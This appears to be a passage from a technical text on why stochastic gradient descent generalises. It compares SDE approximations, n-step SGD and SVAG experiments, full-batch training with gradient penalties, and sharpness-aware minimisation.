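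The product $m\epsilon$ equals $N\epsilon/B$, which is both Smith and Le's noise scale and the SDE time per epoch. At a fixed temperature, the approximation therefore gets worse with a larger training set but not with a smaller batch. It is least reliable at high noise scales, where SGD is supposed to help most.

Analysing one step at a time avoids the condition on $m\epsilon$. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), a step on minibatch $k$ follows the gradient flow of $C_k+\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla C_k\rVert^2$. This requires only that $\epsilon$ be small, but the flow changes with every batch, so the result doesn't give a single loss that training minimises.

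The modified loss also describes only the average over batch orders, while a real training run has one sequence of orders. In the one-weight example at $\epsilon=0.1$, repeating the same order in every epoch would take the weight to $-0.62$ or $-0.46$, depending on the order. Each is 0.08 from the mean, twice the shift of 0.04 that the theory is meant to explain. Smith and colleagues show that running every second epoch in reverse order removes this scatter up to order $\epsilon^2$, but nobody trains networks that way by default.

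The modified loss also fails near the learning rate at which training becomes unstable. There the weights oscillate across steep directions, as in the last row of the first table, and the series in powers of $\epsilon$ does not converge. Smith and colleagues leave open whether such oscillations contribute to the benefit. They cite Lewkowycz and colleagues, whose wide networks, trained on the full batch with a squared loss, did best on test data at learning rates close to divergence.

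### Shuffled and independent batches

Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, relaxes the condition on the step size by allowing $m\epsilon$ times the curvature to be large, though he still assumes that the weights move little during an epoch. By his estimates, $m\epsilon$ ranges from below 1 to several hundred in common training set-ups, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

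He finds that the variance penalty remains strong mainly in flat directions. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, it weakens to about $2/(m\epsilon\lambda)$ of its full strength once $m\epsilon\lambda$ is large. At $m\epsilon=24$ and a curvature of 10, less than a hundredth of the penalty remains. Shuffled SGD would then descend steep directions much as gradient descent does, and drift along flat ones towards places where the examples' gradients agree. This account is more realistic, but in general the drift is no longer the gradient of any modified loss.

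In a small test, Beneventano trained a ReLU network on one-dimensional data with full-batch gradient descent until it got stuck in a poor local minimum. When he continued with shuffled SGD at the same learning rate, the network moved along a flat region and reached a global minimum. SGD with independent draws also reached it, but more slowly and with larger oscillations.

His analysis also shows how much the 2021 result depends on shuffling. If the batches are drawn independently, the same minibatch can recur within an epoch, and these repeats restore, on average, exactly the terms that are missing from a shuffled epoch. To second order, the mean path then matches that of full-batch gradient descent, which has the full-gradient penalty but not the variance penalty. In the one-weight example with independent draws at $\epsilon=0.1$, the average step takes $w$ to $0.8w-0.1$, so the mean settles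 at the plain minimum of $-0.5$. Lan and colleagues write that sampling with replacement leads to an analogous variance penalty. That is true of each step compared with the flow on its own minibatch, but not of the mean path.

Li, Malladi and Arora found a negligible difference in performance between shuffling and independent draws on CIFAR-10, which is a problem for the 2021 explanation. If the variance penalty came only from shuffling and were the main cause of the benefit, independent draws should have done worse.

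One possible resolution is that independent noise causes its own drift along curved valleys. With label noise of variance $s^2$, the force was $-\tfrac{Ts^2}{4}\lambda'(v)$. Since $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma=s^2\lambda(v)$ in that case, this is exactly the downhill force of the penalty $\tfrac{T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. The order of the batches and random scatter thus lead to the same penalty for label noise, but other kinds of noise give a different force.

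If random scatter produces most of the bias in practice, the penalty would be an effect of noise with strength $T$ rather than a competing explanation. Adding the penalty explicitly can't settle this, because doing so reproduces the bias without showing what causes it. The two theories make different predictions only when the step size changes while the temperature stays fixed.

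## Two tests at a fixed temperature: n-step SGD and SVAG

Separating the effect of step length from that of temperature requires shortening the steps while keeping $\epsilon/B$ the same. Lowering $\epsilon$ and $B$ together does this, but $B$ cannot go below one example. In 2021 two groups found ways to shorten the steps further. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind and Google split each SGD step into many small steps on the same minibatch, and test accuracy fell. Li and colleagues at Princeton took small steps on fresh minibatches with amplified noise, and test accuracy usually stayed the same.

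### Many small steps on one minibatch

The first algorithm, n-step SGD, works as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of $B$ examples.
2. Take $n$ gradient steps on it with learning rate $\epsilon/n$, recomputing the gradient after each one.
3. Draw the next minibatch and repeat.

With $n=1$, this is ordinary SGD. Smith and colleagues call $\epsilon/n$ the bare learning rate and $\epsilon$ the effective learning rate. If $\epsilon=0.16$ and $n=16$, each step has a bare learning rate of 0.01, and the 16 steps on each minibatch span 0.16 units of SDE time.

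One round on minibatch $k$ moves the weights by

$$-\epsilon\nabla C_k+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\nabla^2C_k\,\nabla C_k+\text{terms of order }\epsilon^3 .$$

The first term is exactly an SGD step, with the same mean and noise. If the batches are drawn independently, then SGD and n-step SGD stay close to the same SDE as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Smith and colleagues argue that if ordinary SGD is already close to this SDE at practical learning rates, changing $n$ should make little difference to test accuracy after the same number of epochs.

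The finite-step theory makes a different prediction. Taking $n$ steps on one minibatch restores a share $1-1/n$ of the terms that a shuffled epoch lacks, in which a minibatch's update affects its own gradient. The modified loss becomes

$$C(\omega)+\frac{\epsilon}{4mn}\sum_{k}\lVert\nabla C_k(\omega)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $m$ is again the number of minibatches per epoch. The strength of the penalty now depends on the bare learning rate. At $n=16$ it is a sixteenth of its strength in SGD with the same $\epsilon$ and $B$.

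### Lower accuracy on CIFAR-10

Smith and colleagues trained a 16-4 Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. The network had no batch normalisation and used SkipInit, an initialisation that makes deep residual networks trainable without it. They trained for 400 epochs, keeping the learning rate constant for the first 200 and then halving it every 40. For each $n$ they tried a range of bare learning rates, and at each rate they averaged the best five of seven runs.

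The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% at $n=1$ to 88.8% at $n=16$. The $n=16$ runs made as many passes over the data as the $n=1$ runs and 16 times as many updates, so too few updates cannot explain the drop.

To check whether the extra updates had lowered accuracy, the researchers ran a second comparison in which every run made the same number of updates, so runs with larger $n$ lasted for fewer epochs. Smaller values of $n$ still did better. In a third comparison, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each $n$, and accuracy still fell as $n$ grew.

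The runs that reached 93.5% with SGD and 88.8% with 16-step SGD used separately tuned learning rates, so their temperatures may differ. But 88.8% is the best that 16-step SGD reached at any learning rate in the search. If the search included a sixteenth of SGD's best learning rate, 16-step SGD did no better than 88.8% at the temperature where SGD reached 93.5%.

Smith and colleagues conclude that, at least for this network and dataset, the generalisation benefit "is not controlled by the temperature of the associated SDE". They attribute it to the implicit regularisation that comes from finite steps. They argue that a larger $n$ lowers the largest bare learning rate at which training is stable, which weakens this regularisation and reduces accuracy.

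### A different pattern on Fashion-MNIST

They repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, using a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 4,096 units. They used a batch size of 16 and no learning-rate decay, weight decay or data augmentation. Some runs lasted 400 epochs and others 6 million updates.

Runs with different $n$ reached similar test accuracy whenever they had the same bare learning rate $\epsilon/n$. At the same bare learning rate, 16-step SGD has 16 times the temperature of ordinary SGD. The curves did not line up when plotted against $\epsilon$, as they should have if $\epsilon/B$ determined accuracy here.

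However, this network reached about the same accuracy whatever the number of steps $n$ on each minibatch, provided the learning rate was tuned for each $n$. This held over a range of training lengths. The largest stable bare learning rate also seemed to be the same for every $n$. Smith and colleagues suggest that the gradients of different examples may be nearly perpendicular in such a large network, so that repeated steps on one minibatch barely change the loss on the others.

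On both datasets, the effective temperature is a poor predictor of the accuracy of n-step SGD, though the large loss of accuracy appeared only on CIFAR-10.

### Small steps with amplified noise

Li and colleagues set out to simulate the SDE itself. The standard method, Euler–Maruyama, needs the full-batch gradient and the gradient covariance at every fine time step. For a network with ten million weights, that covariance matrix has $10^{14}$ entries. Their alternative, Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG), needs only two minibatches per step. With $C_a$ and $C_b$ for the losses on two independent minibatches of size $B$, the update is

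$$\omega_{i+1}=\omega_i-\frac{\epsilon}{l}\left[\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,\nabla C_a(\omega_i)+\frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,\nabla C_b(\omega_i)\right].$$

The two weights in the bracket add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to $l$, so the covariance of the gradient error grows from $\Sigma/B$ to $l\,\Sigma/B$. One step adds noise with covariance

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{l^2}\cdot\frac{l\,\Sigma}{B}=\frac{\epsilon^2\Sigma}{lB},$$

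and $l$ steps together add $\epsilon^2\Sigma/B$, the same as one SGD step. The drift over $l$ steps also matches one SGD step to first order. Every value of $l$ therefore has the same SDE, with the same $T$.

| $l$ | Weight on first minibatch | Weight on second minibatch | Step length | Gradient variance | Skewness of the noise per $\epsilon$ of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SGD) | 1 | 0 | $\epsilon$ | 1 × | 1 × |
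| 4 | 1.82 | −0.82 | $\epsilon/4$ | 4 × | 0.34 × |
| 16 | 3.28 | −2.28 | $\epsilon/16$ | 16 × | 0.09 × |

The last column gives the summed third moment of the noise relative to SGD's. It shows that SVAG also makes the accumulated noise more Gaussian. Lowering $\epsilon$ and $B$ in proportion would leave the skewness of the accumulated noise unchanged, even if batches could contain fractions of an example, and the limit could be a process with jumps instead of the usual SDE.

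The convergence theorem says that for a fixed learning rate, a fixed time horizon $\tau$ and any suitably smooth function $h$ of the weights,

$$\max_{k\le l\tau/\epsilon}\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,h(\omega_k)-\mathbb{E}\,h(\omega(k\epsilon/l))\,\big|\le\frac{K}{l},$$

where $K$ does not depend on $l$. Earlier theorems needed a tiny $\epsilon$, at which the noise itself disappears. Here $\epsilon$ keeps its practical value and only $l$ has to be large.

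The proof replaces SVAG with the SDE one step at a time. The first three moments of a single step agree up to terms of order $1/l^2$, and there are $l\tau/\epsilon$ steps, so the total error is of order $1/l$. The theorem assumes independent draws and gradients that change smoothly with the weights. Normalised networks can violate the smoothness condition when their weights are near zero, but the result still holds if the weights stay away from zero and infinity during training. The size of $K$ is unknown, so only experiments can show how large $l$ has to be.

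### The simulated SDE in image classifiers

Li and colleagues raised $l$ from 1 to as much as 32 and checked whether the accuracy curves changed. Most runs started with a learning rate of 0.8. They used step schedules, and on CIFAR-10 they also tried cosine and triangular ones.

| Network and dataset | Normalisation | $B$ | As $l$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | batch or group | 128 | stays close to SGD |
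| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | batch, group or none | 128 | stays close to SGD |
| PreResNet-32, SVHN | batch or group | 128 | stays close to SGD |
| Wide PreResNet-32 and VGG19, CIFAR-100 | batch | 128 | stays close to SGD |
| Wide PreResNet-32 and VGG19, CIFAR-100 | group | 128 | becomes more accurate than SGD |
| PreResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | batch | 1,024 | departs from SGD |
| PreResNet-32, SVHN | group | 1,024 | departs from SGD |

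In the standard settings, cutting the step length by a factor of up to 32 reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the generalisation benefit requires long steps. It also fits the earlier finding that Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance works as well as SGD's own noise.

The runs with batches of 1,024 applied the linear scaling rule in the range where it fails. On SVHN, the rule raises the learning rate from 0.8 at $B=128$ to 6.4 at $B=1{,}024$. Li and colleagues report that in such cases SGD gets worse while the SDE "remains good". They infer that the finite-step terms missing from the SDE may not help generalisation much.

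That inference is weaker than the result in the standard settings, for two reasons. First, the large-batch and small-batch runs have the same $T$ and the same SDE time per epoch, so they approximate the same SDE. If SVAG matches SGD at $B=128$, then a converged simulation at $B=1{,}024$ should do well too. Second, the finite-step theory allows that steps can be too long. In the Wide-ResNet experiments with the explicit penalty, test accuracy rose with the learning rate and then fell, so harm at a learning rate of 6.4 does not rule out a benefit at a moderate one. The group-normalised networks on CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence, because shorter steps improved their accuracy at an ordinary batch size.

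*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports further support for the SDE in smaller models. It simulates the SDE using steps a tenth as long as SGD's and ten times as many of them. The simulated runs behaved qualitatively like SGD in every model tested, whereas gradient flow without noise produced no sparse features. Deep networks required too much compute to simulate this way. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* extends SVAG to optimisers such as Adam. The simulation then needs $l^2$ steps for each original step, because SDE time for these optimisers is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

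### Four variances in one bowl

Both algorithms shorten the steps and keep the same SDE to first order, yet they gave opposite results on CIFAR-10. A quadratic loss with one weight $\omega$ shows that they have different limits. In this example, the loss has curvature $\lambda$ and every minibatch gradient is $\lambda\omega+\xi$, where the error $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2/B$.

The minimum of the minibatch loss is then at $-\xi/\lambda$. During a round of n-step SGD, the distance to this point shrinks by the factor $\rho=(1-\epsilon\lambda/n)^n$, so

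$$\omega_{i+1}=\rho\,\omega_i-(1-\rho)\frac{\xi}{\lambda}.$$

In units of $\sigma^2/(\lambda^2B)$, the long-run variance is $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. As $n$ grows, $\rho$ approaches $e^{-\epsilon\lambda}$ and the variance approaches $\tanh(\epsilon\lambda/2)$. The same kind of calculation for the other methods gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{\epsilon\lambda}{2-\epsilon\lambda}}_{\text{SGD}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\epsilon\lambda}{2}}_{\text{SDE}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\epsilon\lambda}{2-\epsilon\lambda/l}}_{\text{SVAG}}\qquad\underbrace{\tanh\frac{\epsilon\lambda}{2}}_{n\text{-step SGD, large }n}$$

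| $\epsilon\lambda$ | SGD | SDE | SVAG, $l=4$ | SVAG, $l=16$ | 16-step SGD | n-step SGD, large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1.9 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

SVAG tends to the SDE at every learning rate, in line with the theorem. n-step SGD has a different limit, in which the weights follow the smooth downhill path of one minibatch for a time $\epsilon$, then that of the next. A weight on such a path never passes the minibatch's minimum, so the variance stays below 1 however large $\epsilon$ is. The SDE's variance has no such bound, because its noise changes at every instant.

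SGD differs from all the others at large $\epsilon\lambda$, and its variance becomes infinite at $\epsilon\lambda=2$. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) traces this threshold to a term that the ordinary SDE lacks. In the SDE, the variance $V$ of a single weight changes at the rate $-2\lambda V+T\sigma^2$, and finite steps add $\epsilon\lambda^2V$ to this rate. Setting the total rate to zero gives SGD's stationary variance exactly, although the continuous-time rates are approximate when $\epsilon\lambda$ is large.

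Real networks also deviate from the quadratic picture. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, measured these deviations in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a moving average of past gradients. With smooth activations, the deviations were consistent with curvature that changes as the weights move.

The bowl example proves that n-step SGD does not simulate the SDE at a finite learning rate, but it does not explain the loss of nearly five points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The variances of the SDE and of n-step SGD with large $n$ have a relative difference of only about $(\epsilon\lambda)^2/12$, which is 8% at $\epsilon\lambda=1$. SVAG lowers the variance almost as much as n-step SGD does, and in most networks it did so without losing accuracy. If the lower variance inside a bowl caused the loss of accuracy, SVAG should have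 lost accuracy too.

### How long each minibatch acts

A larger difference appears when the noise varies across parameter space. The claim that n-step SGD has the same SDE as SGD rests on neglecting displacements of order $\epsilon^2$ per round. But minibatch noise adds a variance of $\epsilon^2\Sigma/B$ per round, which is also of order $\epsilon^2$. Two algorithms can therefore agree to first order and still differ in the average effect of their noise.

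For n-step SGD one can calculate the difference from the expansion of a single round. With independent draws, the average of the second term, per unit of SDE time, is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{4}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\nabla\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2+\frac{T}{4}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\nabla\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma .$$

The second part pushes the weights towards places where gradients vary more between examples. It is proportional to temperature and opposes the drift that random scatter causes along a valley. With label noise, that drift pushes the weights in the direction that reduces $\tfrac{T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$, so n-step SGD cancels all but $1/n$ of it. SVAG draws new minibatches at every small step and leaves the drift intact.

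The sparse regression model of Pesme and colleagues shows how this could affect predictions. Noise favours sparse solutions there because each SGD step multiplies the product $w_+w_-$ of a coefficient's two weights by $1-\epsilon^2r^2x^2$, for an example with input $x$ and residual $r$. The other two algorithms change the product as follows:

- A round of n-step SGD multiplies it by about $1-\epsilon^2r^2x^2/n$, because each of the $n$ factors is only $1-(\epsilon/n)^2r^2x^2$.
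- Each SVAG step is $l$ times shorter, but the squared gradient noise is $l$ times larger, so $l$ steps shrink the product by about as much as one SGD step when noise dominates the gradient.

In the earlier numerical example, the weights started at 0.1, and SGD's noise led it to the same solution as gradient flow started at 0.014. With the same training curve, 16-step SGD would correspond to a start of about 0.088, and n-step SGD with very large $n$ to the original 0.1. The SDE still gives 0.014, because Pesme and colleagues derived that value from an SDE. At an unchanged $\epsilon/B$, n-step SGD would therefore lose most of the bias towards sparse solutions, while a faithful simulation of the SDE would keep it.

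The next table compares what the two algorithms change as $n$ or $l$ grows, with $\epsilon$ and $B$ fixed.

| | n-step SGD | SVAG |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each step | $\epsilon/n$ | $\epsilon/l$ |
| Time before new minibatches | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon/l$ |
| Penalty on the full gradient | divided by $n$ | divided by $l$ |
| Drift due to label noise | divided by $n$ | unchanged |
| Limit | smooth descent on one minibatch after another | the SDE |

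This removes most of the apparent contradiction. If the benefit comes from noise-driven drift, n-step SGD should do worse than SGD and SVAG should do as well, which is the pattern on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST runs also fit, because the drift that remains in n-step SGD has strength $\epsilon/(nB)$ per unit of SDE time and so depends on the bare learning rate. The finite-step theory explains both n-step results equally well, since its penalty has the same factor of $1/n$. It explains the SVAG result less well, unless the useful part of the penalty is the part that depends on gradient variance and that part comes from random scatter.

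The large-batch experiments of Novack and colleagues point towards that part, because their gradient penalty restored small-batch accuracy only when the micro-batches were small enough for the variance to dominate. The drift explanation is still a hypothesis for deep networks. Exact calculations support it in small models, but neither 2021 paper measured the drift in a Wide-ResNet or a PreResNet.

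### Differences between the two experiments

The groups also trained different networks in different ways. The Wide-ResNet in the n-step test had no normalisation layers, while most of the SVAG networks did. A normalised network partly adjusts its own relative step size as the length of its weights changes, and SVAG hardly disturbs this adjustment as long as the noise is larger than the full gradient. But normalisation probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because VGG16 without it also gave the same accuracy under SVAG.

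Smith and colleagues also tuned the learning rate at each $n$, whereas Li and colleagues kept the learning rate and schedule of the SGD run. Tuning SVAG separately could only raise its best accuracy, so the lack of tuning does not weaken Li and colleagues' main result. But without that tuning, their comparison cannot show whether SGD and the SDE have the same best temperature.

Stability limits may have contributed to the n-step result. In a single bowl, n-step SGD is stable up to a bare learning rate of $2/\lambda$, whatever $n$ is. Minibatches that disagree about the curvature change this. Suppose half of them have curvature 3 and half have curvature −1, with a shared stationary point and an average curvature of 1. The mean squared distance from that point shrinks only if the effective learning rate $\epsilon$ is below these limits:

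| Algorithm | Largest stable $\epsilon$ | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16-step SGD | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| SVAG, $l=16$ | 0.49 | 0.031 |
| SDE | 0.50 | none |

Repeated steps on a minibatch with negative curvature carry the weight further away each time. n-step SGD therefore has to use a much lower bare learning rate, as Smith and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. If the best temperature for the Wide-ResNet lay close to SGD's stability limit, 16-step SGD may not have been able to reach it, and part of the drop in accuracy could reflect instability instead of a missing penalty. Neither the stable bare learning rate nor the best accuracy fell on Fashion-MNIST.

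Shuffling is central to the theory of Smith and colleagues but made little difference in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues give two reasons for the discrepancy. The analysis behind the modified loss may require smaller learning rates than they used, and it describes a single epoch, while they trained for hundreds.

The main weakness of the SVAG evidence is that it consists of accuracy curves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching curves do not verify the convergence in their theorem, which concerns the distribution of the weights. Two algorithms can reach the same accuracy at quite different weights. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that gradient descent with added noise does not settle at the same curvature as SGD, even when the noise has SGD's covariance. It concludes that standard SDEs cannot describe where SGD converges in networks whose curvature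 tends to rise during training. If that is right, the SDE may be a good model of how well SGD generalises even though it poorly describes the weights SGD reaches.

### What each test rules out

The n-step experiments rule out the most literal form of the strong claim by showing that an algorithm can have the same $\epsilon$, $B$ and first-order SDE as SGD and still generalise differently. The experiments do not show that the SDE generalises worse than SGD, because n-step SGD does not converge to the SDE at a fixed learning rate.

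The SVAG experiments show that long steps aren't necessary for good generalisation in several image classifiers at a batch size of 128. In those networks, the generalisation benefit also can't depend mainly on the penalty on the full gradient, because SVAG divides that penalty by $l$. But the experiments compare SGD with an SDE at only one temperature per setting, so they don't show that temperature determines test accuracy. They also don't rule out a penalty on gradient variance, arising from the noise, as an explanation.

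Neither group tested the other's algorithm. A direct comparison would train one network with both algorithms, using the same $\epsilon$ and $B$ and setting $n=l$ so that both take steps of the same length. If n-step SGD still did worse, step length could not be the reason, and the most likely cause would be how long each minibatch acts.

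## Full-batch training without minibatch noise

Another way to test the role of temperature is to remove minibatch noise by using the whole training set at every step. If the network still matches SGD, the noise isn't necessary for good generalisation. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) matched SGD this way on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*.

### From 75% to 95.7%

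Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained with SGD for 300 epochs, with batches of 128, momentum and a peak learning rate of 0.1. They then computed the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step and changed one part of the training procedure at a time. From the third row on, each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
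| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, peak learning rate 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| Peak learning rate doubled to 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the initial gap of 20 points came from poor optimisation. With SGD's settings, 300 full-batch steps left the average training loss at 0.52, against 0.0017 for SGD. Simply raising the learning rate would not have fixed this, because full-batch training was already unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss. Clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.25, which limits how far the weights can move in one step. With longer training and clipping, the training loss matched SGD's, but accuracy was still 1.9 points lower.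 Those 1.9 points are the part that a theory of generalisation has to explain. (Li, Malladi and Arora's noiseless run, which reached only 75.5%, had also suffered from instability.)

How much each ingredient seems to contribute depends on the order they are added in. Removing them from the final recipe gives a different ranking. Accuracy falls to 86.3% with 300 steps instead of 3,000, to 91.1% without clipping and to about 93.8% without the penalty. The higher learning rate helped only in combination with the penalty.

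The recipe also worked on other networks with almost no retuning. Full-batch training beat SGD by 0.3 to 0.4 points on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16 it was 0.5 points behind, which is less than the variation between SGD runs.

### Training with no randomness at all

These runs still used random crops and flips, so the full-batch gradient varied a little from step to step. Without any augmentation, the full-batch recipe reached 89.2%, while SGD reached 84.3% with its usual settings and 90.1% with a doubled learning rate.

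To keep the benefit of augmentation without the randomness, Geiping and colleagues generated ten augmented versions of every image before training and kept them fixed. On these 500,000 images, the full-batch recipe reached 95.11% in a single run, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Exceeding 95% without random augmentation therefore depends on a larger dataset, but not on randomness during training. Rounding errors on the graphics processors don't explain the result either, since repeating the main experiment in a fully deterministic mode gave 95.66%.

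### Blocks of data inside the penalty

The penalty is the implicit regulariser from the 2021 analysis of finite steps, written into the loss explicitly. Geiping and colleagues divide the training set into fixed blocks and penalise the average squared gradient of the blocks, with a coefficient of $\epsilon/4$. Differentiating this penalty exactly is expensive, so they approximate it. For block $k$, with loss $C_k$, they compute the gradient, move the weights a distance of 0.01 along it, compute the gradient again and compare the two:

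$$\tfrac12\nabla\lVert\nabla C_k\rVert^2\approx\frac{\nabla C_k(\omega+h\nabla C_k)-\nabla C_k(\omega)}{h},\qquad h=\frac{0.01}{\lVert\nabla C_k\rVert}.$$

The earlier example with one weight and two minibatches shows what this adds. At the plain minimum, $w=-0.5$, the two gradients, $-1.5$ and $1.5$, cancel, so ordinary full-batch descent doesn't move the weight. The curvatures are 1 and 3, so the formula gives $-1.5$ and $4.5$ for the two blocks, which average 1.5. Multiplying by $\epsilon/2$ at $\epsilon=0.1$ gives a gradient of 0.075, which pushes the weight below $-0.5$, as shuffled SGD does on average.

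*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) offers an intuition for why such a push might help. Suppose the only animals photographed in snow are huskies, so a network could learn to associate snow with dogs. A minibatch without these photos does not reinforce the association, and a large enough step on it can weaken the association. The full batch always contains the huskies. The value of snow as a clue differs between blocks, and the penalty favours weights at which such differences are smaller. This is only an intuition, since an epoch of SGD includes the same husky photos as one full-batch step.

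The blocks reintroduce minibatch structure without sampling noise, and the ratio of learning rate to block size still controls the regularisation. With blocks of $b$ images, the penalty contains the trace of the gradient covariance $\Sigma$ with a weight of about $\epsilon/(4b)$, the same form as the implicit penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD with batches of $b$. At $\epsilon=0.8$ and $b=32$, $\epsilon/b$ is 0.025, which is 32 times $\epsilon/B$ in the SGD baseline. Momentum strengthens SGD's implicit penalty, so the real difference is probably smaller.

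The small blocks improved accuracy only through the penalty. Batch normalisation used the same blocks and could also have explained the improvement, but without the penalty, reducing the blocks from 128 to 32 images lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.85% to 93.43%.

The finite-difference approximation may itself have an effect. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) reports that it generalises better than exact differentiation. In a preliminary comparison by Geiping and colleagues, the two were nearly equal, at 94.20% and 94.34%, so the approximation is unlikely to account for the whole result.

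### Evidence from sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a related training method, moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original position. Its results suggest that the size of the block of examples used to compute the uphill move is crucial. SAM brings little or no benefit when that block is the full training set. It works better with a minibatch, and better still when each minibatch is split into smaller blocks, each with its own uphill move.

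Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, explain this pattern with an SDE. For a simplified version of SAM in which the uphill move is $\rho$ times the block's gradient, the drift contains the penalty

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2+\frac1b\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma\Big).$$

With $\rho=\epsilon/2$, this is the penalty that Geiping and colleagues used, apart from a negligible term in $1/N$. Computing the uphill step on the full training set removes the covariance term. Smaller blocks strengthen that term without changing $\epsilon$ or $B$, so SAM's accuracy can improve at a fixed temperature. The formula for standard SAM is more complicated, but it depends on block size in a similar way.

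The uphill move also has to come from the same minibatch as the gradient. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced the noise in the uphill move with noise from another minibatch, and concludes that noise from the same minibatch is essential to SAM's benefit. The theory predicts this, because the noise of an independent minibatch averages out and leaves no covariance penalty.

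### Which penalties recover small-batch accuracy

Geiping and colleagues used only CIFAR-10. The micro-batch penalties of Novack and colleagues, the counterpart of Geiping's blocks, also worked on three other image datasets, though with batches of 5,120 images as a stand-in for the full set. On CIFAR-10 they also tested a VGG11 without batch normalisation, where the penalty again worked best with small micro-batches:

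| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small-batch SGD | 78.2% |
| Large batch, no penalty | 73.9% |
| Large batch, penalty on micro-batches of 100 | 76.9% |
| Large batch, penalty on micro-batches of 1,000 | 75.2% |
| Large batch, penalty on micro-batches of 2,500 | 75.1% |

Penalising one micro-batch per step worked about as well as penalising all of them. With large micro-batches of 2,560 images, the Fisher penalty reached only 65.4% on CIFAR-100, below the result without a penalty, but 37.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, ten points above the result without one. In theory, the Fisher penalty should depend less on micro-batch size. Gradients for labels drawn from the network's own predictions average to zero, so the penalty contains only variance, and retuning its strength should make up for larger micro-batches. Retuning seems to have mostly worked on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100.

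The penalties that mostly failed act on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. They recovered a sizeable part of the gap, up to about half, only on SVHN. An example's gradient is its Jacobian multiplied by the error at the outputs, so a gradient penalty gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. The Jacobian penalties weight all classes and examples equally or at random. Novack and colleagues suggest that weighting by error may be essential. The Jacobian penalties' poor results also raise doubt about the simplest label-noise theory, in which noise lowers the squared derivatives of the output without regard to error. But these penalties acted on averages over 128 images, so they were not an exact test of that theory.

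Other substitutes use no penalty. One gives every full step the same length, whatever the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised large-batch accuracy from 90.0% to 92.1%, close to the 92.3% of small batches. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 66.8%, against 66.2% for ordinary large batches and 71.2% for small ones. A method that takes only the length of each step from a micro-batch also did well on CIFAR-10 and fell short on CIFAR-100. Someone who tested only CIFAR-10 could have concluded that step length explains the whole gap. Novack and colleagues list Geiping's paper among those that rely on CIFAR-10 alone, but this matters less for its main idea because the gradient penalties also worked on the other datasets.

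But gradient penalties don't help every network. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) compares networks with ReLU activations and networks with GELU, a smooth alternative, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was similar without a penalty, but a gradient penalty improved the GELU networks and made the ReLU networks worse. These experiments penalised the length of the gradient rather than its square, and used ordinary SGD, so they don't contradict the large-batch results. They do suggest that those results may not carry over to other settings.

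### From "not necessary" to "not the cause"

Geiping and colleagues conclude that minibatch noise is not required for generalisation, which is hard to dispute for these image classifiers. They also claim that "any theory that relies exclusively on stochastic properties" is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. This claim is weaker, because noise could still help ordinary SGD generalise even if something else can replace it. When they removed the noise without replacing it, accuracy was 1.9 points lower at the same training loss. It recovered only after they added a penalty designed to copy the effect of minibatches.

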